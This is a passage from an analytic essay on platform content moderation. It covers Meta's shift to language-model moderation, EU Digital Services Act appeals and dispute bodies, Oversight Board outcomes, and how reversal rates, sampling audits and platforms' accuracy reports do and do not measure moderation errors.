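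Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The half refers to review requests, not to staff or to all moderation decisions. The newspaper also reported that Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, a target that press coverage also gave as over 90%. Some retellings, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), omit the limit to certain types of content. The timing is also uncertain, since The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025.

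According to the same report, Meta said that its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. heise online's account suggests that these figures are averages across policies, in which case the results for sexual solicitation were exceptional. Some employees said that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that the main purpose was to save money, although the change could reportedly save it billions of dollars.

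Meta had reportedly been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch removes another company from the upper layers of the prompt stack. But it may also change decisions even if the policy stays the same, since Fasching and Lelkes found that systems from different suppliers differ in what they classify as hate speech. A user whose post was removed after the switch could not learn from the Community Standards why the same words had been acceptable the week before.

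Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models enforce the rules and count the remaining violations, they may misclassify the same posts both times, and those errors won't appear in the count.

The Oversight Board welcomed Meta's plan in March, with reservations. It thought language models might prevent wrongful removals, give users better explanations, serve neglected languages and spare reviewers some disturbing material. It also warned about bias, invented output and poor handling of sarcasm and coded language, and asked for independent oversight and data during the transition. On 1 October it announced, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a study of how companies can use these models while respecting human rights. The study will draw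 on confidential early access to Meta's system, so outsiders will depend on what the board can publish.

### The writers' reasons or their words

Whether policy-as-prompt brings decisions closer to the policy writers' reasons depends partly on which text the model receives. A model given Facebook's early guidance on threats will remove the cook's post because it contains a time, a method and a target, perhaps more reliably than a tired contractor would. If the model instead receives the public rule against credible threats, it has to assess whether this one is credible, and it may identify the post as a joke.

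Facebook moved away from broad standards because reviewers would have disagreed about what they meant. A single model applies one interpretation more consistently than forty reviewers do, even if it sometimes varies between runs. A platform could therefore return to rules that are closer to what its policy staff care about, such as danger, without breaking them down into details that anyone can check. I think this is the best reason to expect the method to improve tracking, provided the staff also test the model's interpretation.

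 Such a model would also repeat one misunderstanding everywhere, whereas forty reviewers at least make different mistakes.

Improving the policy's wording doesn't give the model facts that are missing from the post. Unless the platform also provides the cook's earlier messages to Marc or the replies under the photo, the model has only a photo of a knife and a caption to judge. The platform might still remove the post despite the new exception for jokes between friends, because nothing in the post shows that the cook and Marc are friends.

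A platform could test for this by keeping the policy and the caption the same and changing the circumstances. In one version, Marc replies with a laughing face and a photo of his own knife. In the other, he has blocked the sender twice and asked to be left alone. A model that responds to the writers' reasons should leave up the first post and remove the second. *PolicyShiftGuard* makes it possible to change only the rule, which tests whether a model follows the policy's wording. A model could pass that test and still treat these two posts alike.

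Neumann and colleagues warn that communities may also rewrite their guidelines so that AI doesn't misinterpret them, until the guidelines contain only rules a model can apply.

Meta's systems may not be a pure case of policy-as-prompt. Their training reportedly included past decisions by human reviewers, and Meta hasn't explained in its announcements how much the models rely on the written policy when they judge a post. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This comparison can catch a model that misreads the guidance, but not a fault in the guidance itself. Under Meta's old rule on "shaheed", an experienced reviewer would have removed the complaint about a road named after a listed person, so a model that left it up would have been marked wrong.

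## Appeals and outside review of single cases

An appeal is a user's first chance to add information to the decision about their post. EU law gives users a right to appeal, so much of the public evidence on appeal outcomes comes from Europe.

### The route under EU law

The notice that the cook received is a statement of reasons under Article 17 of the DSA. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) lists what it must contain: the restriction, with its duration and territory where relevant; the facts the platform relied on; whether it used automated means; the rule and why the post falls under it; and how to seek redress. The explanation of why the post falls under the rule is the most useful part for an appeal. If the platform cites only "violence and incitement", the cook has to guess what went wrong, but if it explains that the post specifies a time, a method and a target, the cook can reply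 that the target is a friend.

Brandes drew 25 statements of reasons from the Commission's public database, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its work. The sample is tiny, it gives a small platform the same weight as Facebook, and a user may have received a fuller notice than the database copy. Still, it shows that some platforms file statements that explain very little about the decision.

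Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal complaint system that covers removals, account suspensions and decisions to leave up a reported post. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also send the user a reasoned answer and mention the options outside the platform. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

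Many users would take this to mean that a person reads every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording allows more distant supervision. On that reading, staff could set the rules for an automated complaint system and check its work without seeing most of the complaints. Staff would then direct appeals through policy too, and the cook's explanation might go to another piece of software.

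Article 21 of the DSA provides for outside dispute bodies as an alternative to court. When *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reviewed the early results, regulators had certified nine of these bodies in eight member states. Users generally pay nothing, and platforms cover the costs. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

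Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* reports that the centre started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board. When it receives a dispute within its scope, it asks the platform for the post. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Otherwise, its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. That standard would probably help the cook, because the staff would compare the post with the published rule on credible threats rather than the unpublished test the contractor applied.

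### How often users win

Between the time the DSA began to apply and February 2026, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

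Newer figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and made roughly 10,300 decisions. It could look at the content in only about 2,900 of those cases:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of their content | nearly 600 | 52% |
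| Content the platform left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of their account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | about 2,900 | 59% |

The other 72% of decisions were defaults. If defaults count as wins, users won 88% of the time, but the Centre examined the content and disagreed with the platform in only 17% of its decisions. A success rate for outside review could mean either figure, so anyone quoting one has to define it.

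Default decisions are most common where users have the most to lose, in disputes over suspended accounts. In more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, platforms nearly always failed to send the post that had led to the suspension. Sometimes they said they couldn't find it, and sometimes they sent the user's profile description instead. The user then wins by default, but the platform doesn't have to follow the decision. The Centre hears from frustrated users every week, and it still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

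User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks whether platforms follow its recommendations. The figures appear in a review by Eder and colleagues. Two of them work at User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in presenting outside review as valuable. Some of their figures are unflattering, though. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in about 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and below 7% at Meta. So far, a user's prospects seem to have depended at least as much on the platform as on the merits of the complaint.

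User Rights also gives platforms a chance to reconsider before it rules. They reversed themselves at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Some of these reversals presumably corrected plain mistakes that a second look should already have caught. But platforms pay for the procedure, so they may also give way because it is cheaper.

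### Enforcement against weak appeal systems

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected that users couldn't explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Someone who had lost a Facebook page, for example, couldn't attach a document to prove that it was theirs.

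This is hard to reconcile with the Oversight Board's account that Meta began letting users add context to their appeals in late 2023. In February 2024, users filed more than 7 million appeals over removals under the hate speech rules, and 80% of them added context. One possible explanation is that users could only choose from a list of categories, such as satire or condemnation, and not write in their own words. Such a list is unlikely to include the cook's explanation, "we were cooking against each other".

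On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. It will also cut the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two.

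Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the Commission closed this part of its investigation without finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting. She doubts that a text box and attachments will be enough to overturn wrongful account bans, partly because Meta appears to handle complaints automatically as well. Meta had said in March that people would still decide appeals against disabled accounts. The campaign group Repro Uncensored wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work it will automate. The text box would do little for the cook unless someone who understood the explanation read it.

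Other platforms have faced similar complaints. AliExpress, a shopping site, had earlier made promises that included changes to its complaint system, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is examining whether X lets people appeal when it refuses to remove a post they reported, and whether it tells them that they can. The investigation opened in November 2025 and was still under way in May 2026, according to Carolan's *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* (2026).

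### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Commission's 30% could be much higher than the share of all decisions that platforms get wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a platform removes one million posts, and 5% of the removals are wrong. Of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, 10% appeal, compared with 1% of those whose posts broke a rule. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse about 34% of the removals they review.

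| | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Reversals | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The platform reverses 5,000 of the 14,500 decisions appealed, or 34%. This is about seven times its actual error rate, since only 5% of all its removals were wrong. Appeals correct only one in ten wrongful removals, and the other 45,000 remain because the people affected never appealed.

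The gap depends on how much likelier wrongly affected users are to appeal. Let e be the error rate and k the number of times likelier they are to do so. If review is perfect, then

reversal rate = (e × k) / (e × k + 1 − e)

In the example, e is 0.05 and k is 10. Nobody outside the platforms knows k for the 165 million appeals, and the 30% reversal rate is compatible with very different error rates:

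| k | Error rate that would produce a 30% reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | about 18% |
| 10 | about 4% |
| 50 | under 1% |

Mistakes in the review add to the uncertainty. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful removals they see, the reversal rate in the example drops from 34% to 17%, though the original decisions were no better. This could easily happen if reviewers follow the same faulty guidance as the contractor who removed the cook's joke. A platform can therefore have a low reversal rate because it makes few mistakes or because its reviewers don't recognise them.

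The reversal rate can also fall when an appeal system improves. Suppose the platform makes appealing much easier, so that 20% of wrongly affected users and 3% of the others now appeal. The reversal rate drops to 26%, but twice as many people get their posts back. Meta's new text box and attachments could lower the rate in this way, or raise it by giving reviewers better information. A rise or fall in the rate alone would not show whether Meta's first decisions had improved.

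### Who appeals

In the interview with Hendrix, Douek cited an Oversight Board quarterly report in which appeals from people who wanted their own content restored outnumbered appeals from people who wanted someone else's removed by about twenty to one. People care more about their own posts, so she saw no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times less accurate when it removed posts than when it left them up.

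The skew can mislead a platform that learns about its mistakes mainly from appeals. The invented platform that wrongly removed 80 posts and missed 280 violations could receive twenty complaints about removals for each complaint about a post it left up. Its staff might conclude that the rules were too strict and loosen them, although missed violations were the more common error.

But the skew is smaller at Appeals Centre Europe. There, 39% of eligible disputes came from people or organisations that wanted the platform to remove content, 16% came from users who wanted their own content back, and 44% concerned suspended accounts. Counting the account disputes, users defending their own interests outnumbered those seeking removal by only about three to two.

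Organisations probably explain much of the difference. Someone who sees a hateful post may not spend half an hour filling in a form, but a campaign group can file disputes as part of its work. The Centre credits user groups for its busiest month, so its results partly reflect those groups' priorities. Nearly half of the decisions it made after seeing the content concerned reported hate speech that platforms had left up, and it overturned 70% of those. With more disputes about nudity and fewer about hate speech, the overall figure of 59% would have been lower even if the platforms had behaved no differently.

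### The Oversight Board's rulings and recommendations

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after losing in Meta's own process. Meta can also refer cases or ask for general advice, as it did about the word "shaheed". The Board chooses which cases to hear, and it can take only a tiny fraction of the millions of appeals that Meta can receive in a month. It looks for cases that raise wider questions, so the share of decisions it overturns, like the Commission's 30%, is not an error rate.

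Meta has committed to comply with the Board's decisions on whether a particular post should stay up or come down. When the Board recommends a change to a policy or an enforcement system, Meta must respond publicly but may refuse. The Board's ruling on the Öcalan post was therefore binding only for that post, and its recommendations that could have prevented similar removals were not binding.

Douek pointed out in 2024 that even the Board's binding decisions depend on Meta's continuing consent, because no law gives the Board authority. The Board has some protection against pressure because its members serve fixed terms and its money comes from an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't withdraw funds it has already committed after a decision it dislikes. The Board says Meta has kept its promise to honour the rulings. No other platform has created a comparable body or joined this one.

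In its five-year review, the Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, and concludes that this kind of independent oversight works in practice. Douek credited the Board with real independence, with exposing systems that had been completely opaque, and with meaningful reforms, some of which campaigners had sought for years without success. But she also complained that the Board doesn't track whether users are better off, and the 75% figure doesn't measure that either.

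Counting implemented recommendations also gives equal weight to very different changes. A clearer definition of a banned symbol and a redesign of appeals for billions of users would each count as one. The rate also depends on what the Board asks for, since a cautious board could reach 100% by recommending only what Meta already planned to do.

The later review partly answers Douek, because it includes a few figures on results. After the Board persuaded Meta to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" the country's Supreme Leader, posts containing it rose by 29% on the same Instagram accounts and pages. Evidently, more people could use the slogan without having their posts removed, although the protests may account for some of the rise.

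Douek also argues that the Board cites international human rights law without explaining what view of free speech guides its decisions, and that it has too often avoided a definite answer in the hardest cases. If she is right, this is a serious weakness, because the Board can hear so few cases, and a ruling that settles one post but explains little gives policy staff little to apply to other posts.

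### The case for reviewing single cases

The simplest argument for appeals is that they can give a wronged person something back. A suspended user can lose income, contact with friends and years of photos. Reducing the error rate later does not restore the account of a shopkeeper who was wrongly suspended.

A platform may also owe the cook an answer even if the answer doesn't change the outcome. By removing her joke, it in effect accused her of threatening to stab someone. A reasoned reply addresses whether that accusation was fair, whereas "Our system is right 95% of the time" is equally true for everyone whose post the system removed, including those who did make threats. Eder and colleagues add that good reasons help a user decide whether to go to court. A persuasive decision against the user can save them the expense of a hopeless case.

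Appeals can be a very good way to discover faults that nobody has thought to look for, although they are a poor way to estimate how common errors are, for the reasons in the tables above. In another invented example, a platform makes one million removals a day, and an odd interaction between two rules causes ten wrongful ones. A random sample of 1,000 removals has about a 1% chance of including at least one of the ten. If a tenth of the affected users appeal, the platform will receive an average of one appeal a day about the fault.

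The Board's 2025 case on symbols showed that Meta's internal criteria for identifying hate groups' symbols were much broader than its public explanation, so users could break a rule they had no way of knowing. Meta has promised to publish an update.

Finding errors through complaints only works if somebody connects the complaints and has the power to act. With the Colombian cartoon, that did not happen until the Oversight Board took the case. Outside bodies can also look for patterns. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. A platform could then re-examine those rules, their thresholds and the training its reviewers receive. The 65% comes from only 100 decisions on disputes that users chose to bring, so it is a reason to investigate but does not show how often platforms get such removals wrong overall.

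### Cost, delay and unequal use

Douek's objections are mostly about the burden appeals place on other people. The 165 million appeals come to roughly 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, the platforms would together need about 2,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. That is expensive but doesn't look impossible for companies of this size, so the objection depends mainly on what else those people would be doing.

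Delay weakens the remedy. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to issue a decision. A Czech photographer brought a dispute in December 2025 over an artistic nude, whose nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require, and got the picture back in March. That delay is probably tolerable for a portfolio, but a reversal after 65 days is almost useless for a post about a demonstration next Saturday. Douek made this point about a draft of the DSA that kept appeals open for six months, by which time "The world's moved on."

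Her point applies much less to accounts. A suspended user is still suspended after 65 days, and a successful appeal restores full use of the account from then on. So the case for individual review is strongest for suspensions and other lasting penalties, where outside review in Europe currently works worst. The objection about delay is a good reason to give those cases priority and make platforms hand over the evidence, but not to drop them.

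Unequal use is the hardest objection to answer. Appeals help people who know about them, have the time and can put their case in writing. Appeals Centre Europe handles content in most EU languages, but users must fill in its forms in one of seven. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, after adding Instagram and account suspensions. The increase is surely too large to be explained by platforms making more mistakes, so many people who could have complained in March presumably had no way to do so the previous spring, or didn't know about it.

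Help from organisations can reduce this inequality, as the Centre's figures on hate speech suggest, but it may also shift attention to the groups with the best-organised advocates. A platform could do more by letting a run of successful appeals trigger one of Douek's aggregated claims. This would reach some of the 45,000 people in the example who never appealed, though somebody would still have to complain first.

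### Whether explanations change what users do

Supporters of notices and appeals often also expect that people who understand a decision will accept it more readily and break fewer rules afterwards. Meta has tried a similar approach on a very large scale. Since early 2025, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, it has sent a notice to users who commit a first violation that it considers non-severe. The notice explains the rule and lets the user either appeal or complete a short educational exercise to avoid a strike against their account.

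Over three months, more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users opened the notice. Nearly 3 million of them started the exercise, and over 80% of those on Facebook and 85% of those on Instagram finished it. Meta also reported positive responses to a follow-up survey. These figures show that people will take a short lesson to avoid a penalty, but not whether they behaved differently afterwards or thought the original decision was fair.

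Even a comparison of later violations would be misleading, because users chose whether to take part. If 8% of those who finish the exercise break a rule again within three months, against 14% of those who ignore it, the exercise may have worked, or careful people may be more willing to complete it. To separate these explanations, Meta would have to offer the exercise to a randomly chosen half of first-time violators and compare later violations in that whole half, including those who declined, with those in the other half.

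Measuring perceived fairness needs a similar design. People who win an appeal will tend to call the process fair, so a platform could raise its satisfaction score by reversing more decisions, including correct ones. A better test would randomly assign users to receive either a specific or a generic explanation, leave the outcomes unchanged, and ask both groups whether the platform had treated them fairly. The answers from people who lost their appeals would be the most informative.

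## Measuring and auditing the whole system

People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts a platform judges, so a platform that wants to know its error rate has to look at posts nobody complained about. Since it can't re-check them all, staff can draw a random sample, have people label each post, and use the results to estimate the overall error rate.

### Estimating errors from a sample

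Suppose a platform checks ten million posts in a month and removes 80,000 of them. Staff draw 1,000 of the removed posts at random, and labellers find that 900 broke a rule. The estimated precision is 90%, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The true figure is therefore probably between 88% and 92%. The 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The size of the platform hardly affects the margin, and a sample of 1,000 would have given the same one if the platform had removed 80 million posts.

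To estimate recall, staff also have to look for violations among the 9.92 million posts that the platform left up. They sample another 1,000 from this group, and the labellers find three violations. That suggests a rate of 0.3%, or about 30,000 missed violations. About 72,000 of the removals were correct, so the estimated recall is 72,000 out of 102,000, or 71%.

But the labellers found only three violations, and by chance they might have found one or eight. The 95% interval runs from about 6,000 to 87,000 missed violations, so recall could be between 45% and 92%. To narrow that range to roughly 68% to 73%, they would need to label about 100,000 posts. At 30 seconds a post, that would take over 800 hours, compared with about eight hours for the precision estimate.

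The two samples also give an estimate of prevalence. About 1% of all posts broke a rule, and about 0.3% of the posts still up break one. To estimate prevalence by views, staff would sample views instead of posts, as Facebook does.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how the number of labels needed to estimate a violation rate grows as violations become rarer. An estimate within a fifth of the true rate takes 865 labels if 10% of posts break the rule, 9,508 if 1% do, and 95,941 if 0.1% do.

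One proposal uses stratified sampling to reduce the number of posts people must label. A classifier sorts posts into groups by score, people label a random sample from each group, and each group's result is weighted by its size. Labellers can concentrate on the groups where the classifier is least sure. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide every label. In simulations, the best version reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

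A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in which items are sampled. Wei and colleagues estimated the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed in six Reddit communities. Their estimates ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice, mostly with margins under three percentage points. But they didn't know why moderators had removed each comment, so they counted every removal as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many comments for being off topic, so the true share there could be below 84% by much more than the margin of error.

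### Who decides the correct label

Labellers need a written standard to judge by, and the choice of standard can matter more than sample size. Suppose 40 of the 900 removals that the labellers marked as correct were jokes like the cook's. Precision is 90% under the internal guidance but 86% under the published rule against credible threats. The gap is about twice the margin of error, and labelling more posts won't close it.

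People also disagree about the same text. Wei and colleagues ran their simulations on news comments, each rated by at least ten people, and counted a comment as toxic if half of its raters called it toxic. If the threshold had been 80%, fewer comments would have counted as toxic, and a filter's precision would have been lower even though it removed the same comments.

To measure decisions about illegal content, someone would first have to turn the law on, say, hate speech into instructions that people without legal training could apply. Platforms have already done this for their own rules, so those rules are easier to measure against, but the platform is then judged by a standard it wrote itself.

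Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that a platform's classifiers, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misapply a policy in the same way. The audit would then show high precision and users would win few appeals, because the reviewers and auditors would repeat the classifiers' mistake. All three authors work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical.

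One proposed check needs no sample. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it concedes that the removal was wrong, so reversals give a minimum number of errors, though not the full error rate. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has broken its promise, even if the people who appealed were not typical and a third of the reversals were gestures of goodwill.

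User reports also put an upper bound on recall. If the platform made one million removals, and user reports later led it to confirm 140,000 violations it had left up, its recall can't be higher than 88%.

A high rate of reversals on appeal is evidence of a bad moderation system, but a low rate doesn't mean the system is good. If a platform reverses 5,000 of a million removals, at least 0.5% were wrong, but the true share might be ten times that. A platform could also lower its rate by granting fewer appeals.

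### What the law requires of the system

The DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. Since July 2025, common templates have included accuracy, precision and recall, and the method behind each figure. Platforms had to publish the first reports in this format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

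Under the templates, as quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, platforms report these measures "for automatically removed content". This is odd because recall depends on violations that the platform didn't remove. The law also doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could define it as the share of decisions that weren't overturned on appeal. That figure is easy to calculate, and it improves whenever the platform refuses more appeals. Platforms also don't have to set a target in advance, so a platform that reports a poor figure hasn't missed a target it was required to set.

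The largest platforms must also assess what the law calls systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and damage to elections, and explain how they will reduce them. Outside firms such as KPMG and EY then audit the platforms. KPMG (2026) found that two services due to publish their first audit report in 2025, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not done so by December.

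The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also regulates systems and processes. Services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and have processes for removing such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, judges whether these arrangements are adequate and doesn't rule on individual posts. Missing a single threat wouldn't normally breach the Act, but missing many over time might be evidence of a breach.

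The 2024 European Parliament elections were a chance to check whether platforms' risk plans affected their moderation decisions. In their risk reports, Pinterest and LinkedIn played down election risks because they thought people didn't use them for politics, while Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most measures. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from eight platforms over the eight months around the vote and found no meaningful change in enforcement. Either the platforms changed little, or the database of these statements is too crude to show what they changed. Outsiders can't tell which from the public records, so they can't tell whether the platforms carried out their plans.

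### Accuracy figures in the first common reports

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that eight platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the share of tested items that must have broken a rule if those three figures describe the same items.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
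|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
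| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

In TikTok's row, for example, a recall of 0.938 means that the system caught 938 of every 1,000 violations and missed 62. A precision of 0.976 means that it also acted on about 23 harmless items, for a total of 85 errors. An accuracy of 0.918 means that errors made up 8.2% of all items, so there were about 1,037 items in total for every 1,000 violations.

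Violations surely don't make up 96% of what people post on TikTok, so the company probably calculated its figures on posts it had already flagged or removed. Its own account of the period supports this. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automation had acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, which is the same number as its recall. If "all violating content" means the violations TikTok found, the figure measures how much of the removal work is automated and leaves out violations that nobody found.

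TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the common template applied. The later fall to 91.8% may reflect a change in definition more than a change in moderation.

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. The precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.90, but the reported figure is 0.84. Snap, which owns Snapchat, may have averaged results from different countries or systems. If other platforms did the same, the last column is unreliable for them too. Snap replaced the report with a second version on 1 April 2026.

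Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be badly misleading. Facebook reports 0.52 and X reports 0.987, but Facebook seems to have tested its system on something closer to ordinary traffic, where violations are rare and easy to miss, while X seems to have used a set in which three-quarters of the items broke a rule. Facebook's figure may well be the better guide to real performance. YouTube's 0.0015 is so low that it probably reflects an unusual definition of recall, but Trujillo and colleagues don't give the platforms' definitions.

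The breakdown by language was patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Since classifiers can be much worse in some languages than in others, an overall figure may not show which users get the most errors.

### Two records of the same decisions

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the 630.27 million statements that the platforms had sent to the EU database for the same six months. Both sources should show roughly the same number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. Facebook's counts were close, with 184 million actions in the database and 172 million in its report. But Snapchat had 0.69 million in the database and 19.79 million in its report. For user content on YouTube, the figures were 0.17 million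 and 29.95 million. X reported 20.87 million such actions but sent none to the database.

Sometimes the database held more actions than a company reported. For Snapchat, it held 1,755,538 actions that followed notices of illegal content, while the company's report listed 2,961.

The platforms' own accounts of their automation were also inconsistent. Pinterest marked 99% of its database decisions as only partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation. X marked practically all of its database decisions as made without automation and on the same day the user posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

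All eight platforms had some problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X's statements reached the database after a median delay of 31 days, and TikTok's after almost 18 days, although the law requires platforms to send them without undue delay. Some errors would have been obvious to anyone who checked, such as YouTube's figures showing 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

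Older reports had similar faults. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and De Bruijn, 2025) found that the categories of removals in Instagram's first DSA report added up to 71,400,270 fewer than the stated total of 76,298,413, so the report gave reasons for only about 6% of removals. Spam probably explains much of the gap, since the first report didn't list it and the second listed 29.6 million spam removals. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to 147,746.

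The database's design causes some of the trouble. Platforms must file each decision under one of 17 categories, and Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, show that these overlap. For instance, banned goods fall under both the category for prohibited products and the category for other breaches of a platform's terms. A platform can truthfully file the same removal under either, so a change in the totals may mean only that staff have started choosing the other category.

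Comparing the two records can reveal that at least one is wrong, but it can't show which. Even if they agree, both could be wrong, because platforms supply them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that regulators or approved researchers obtain the moderated posts, work out what the statements of reasons should have contained, and compare that with what the platform filed. They would use AI to classify the posts, which would bring back the problem of who decides the correct label.

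### Compliance in place of judgment

Critics of system-level oversight worry that it rewards whatever companies can count. The legal scholar Daphne Keller calls the result the "compliant speech platform", where decisions about speech become compliance work. Waldman, who admired Douek's proposals, warned in Jotwell that compliance models are "at best risky" unless they are subordinate to the rule of law.

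An auditor can check whether reviewers followed a rule much more easily than whether the rule makes sense. Meta's old ban on calling listed people "shaheed" would probably have done well in an audit of whether reviewers followed it. A platform that expects such audits has a reason to prefer rules that do well in them. It can also influence the results through choices that look technical, such as sample size. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a smaller sample has a wider margin of error, which makes it harder to prove that the platform missed a target.

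Quality checks may also achieve less than their supporters hope. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, used to review a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for quality. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2019 study of the programme found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back on appeal. This counts against Mashaw's case for management controls, but it is evidence from only one programme. That programme also checked drafts one at a time, whereas Mashaw's manager would look for a common cause of errors and fix it.

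One reply to the critics is that platforms set thresholds and serve some languages better than others whether or not they publish figures, but outsiders know less about it when they don't. Researchers found the contradictions in Snapchat's and YouTube's numbers only because the law made the companies publish them.

Wei and colleagues reply that well-chosen measures reflect rights as well as efficiency. They use precision to indicate how well a system respects freedom of expression, and recall to indicate how well it protects people from discrimination. If a platform has to publish both, it can't quietly improve one at the expense of the other. This would prevent the crudest manipulation, but it wouldn't reveal whether the rule being enforced is a bad one.

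Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to declare their targets in advance, separately for each policy, market and language where there are enough cases. They admit that companies would be tempted to set easy targets. To counter this, they would require companies to publish the same targets their managers use internally and to explain any change. They oppose a single compulsory method of measurement because, if it turned out to be wrong, every platform would still have to use it.

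The critics' case seems stronger against duties that a company can meet by writing documents than against audits in which somebody else draws and labels the sample. A regulator could take 2,000 removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages and have native speakers judge them. At two minutes each, that would take 1,600 hours, or about one person's working year, and would measure precision in each language to within one or two percentage points. Measuring recall would take far more work.

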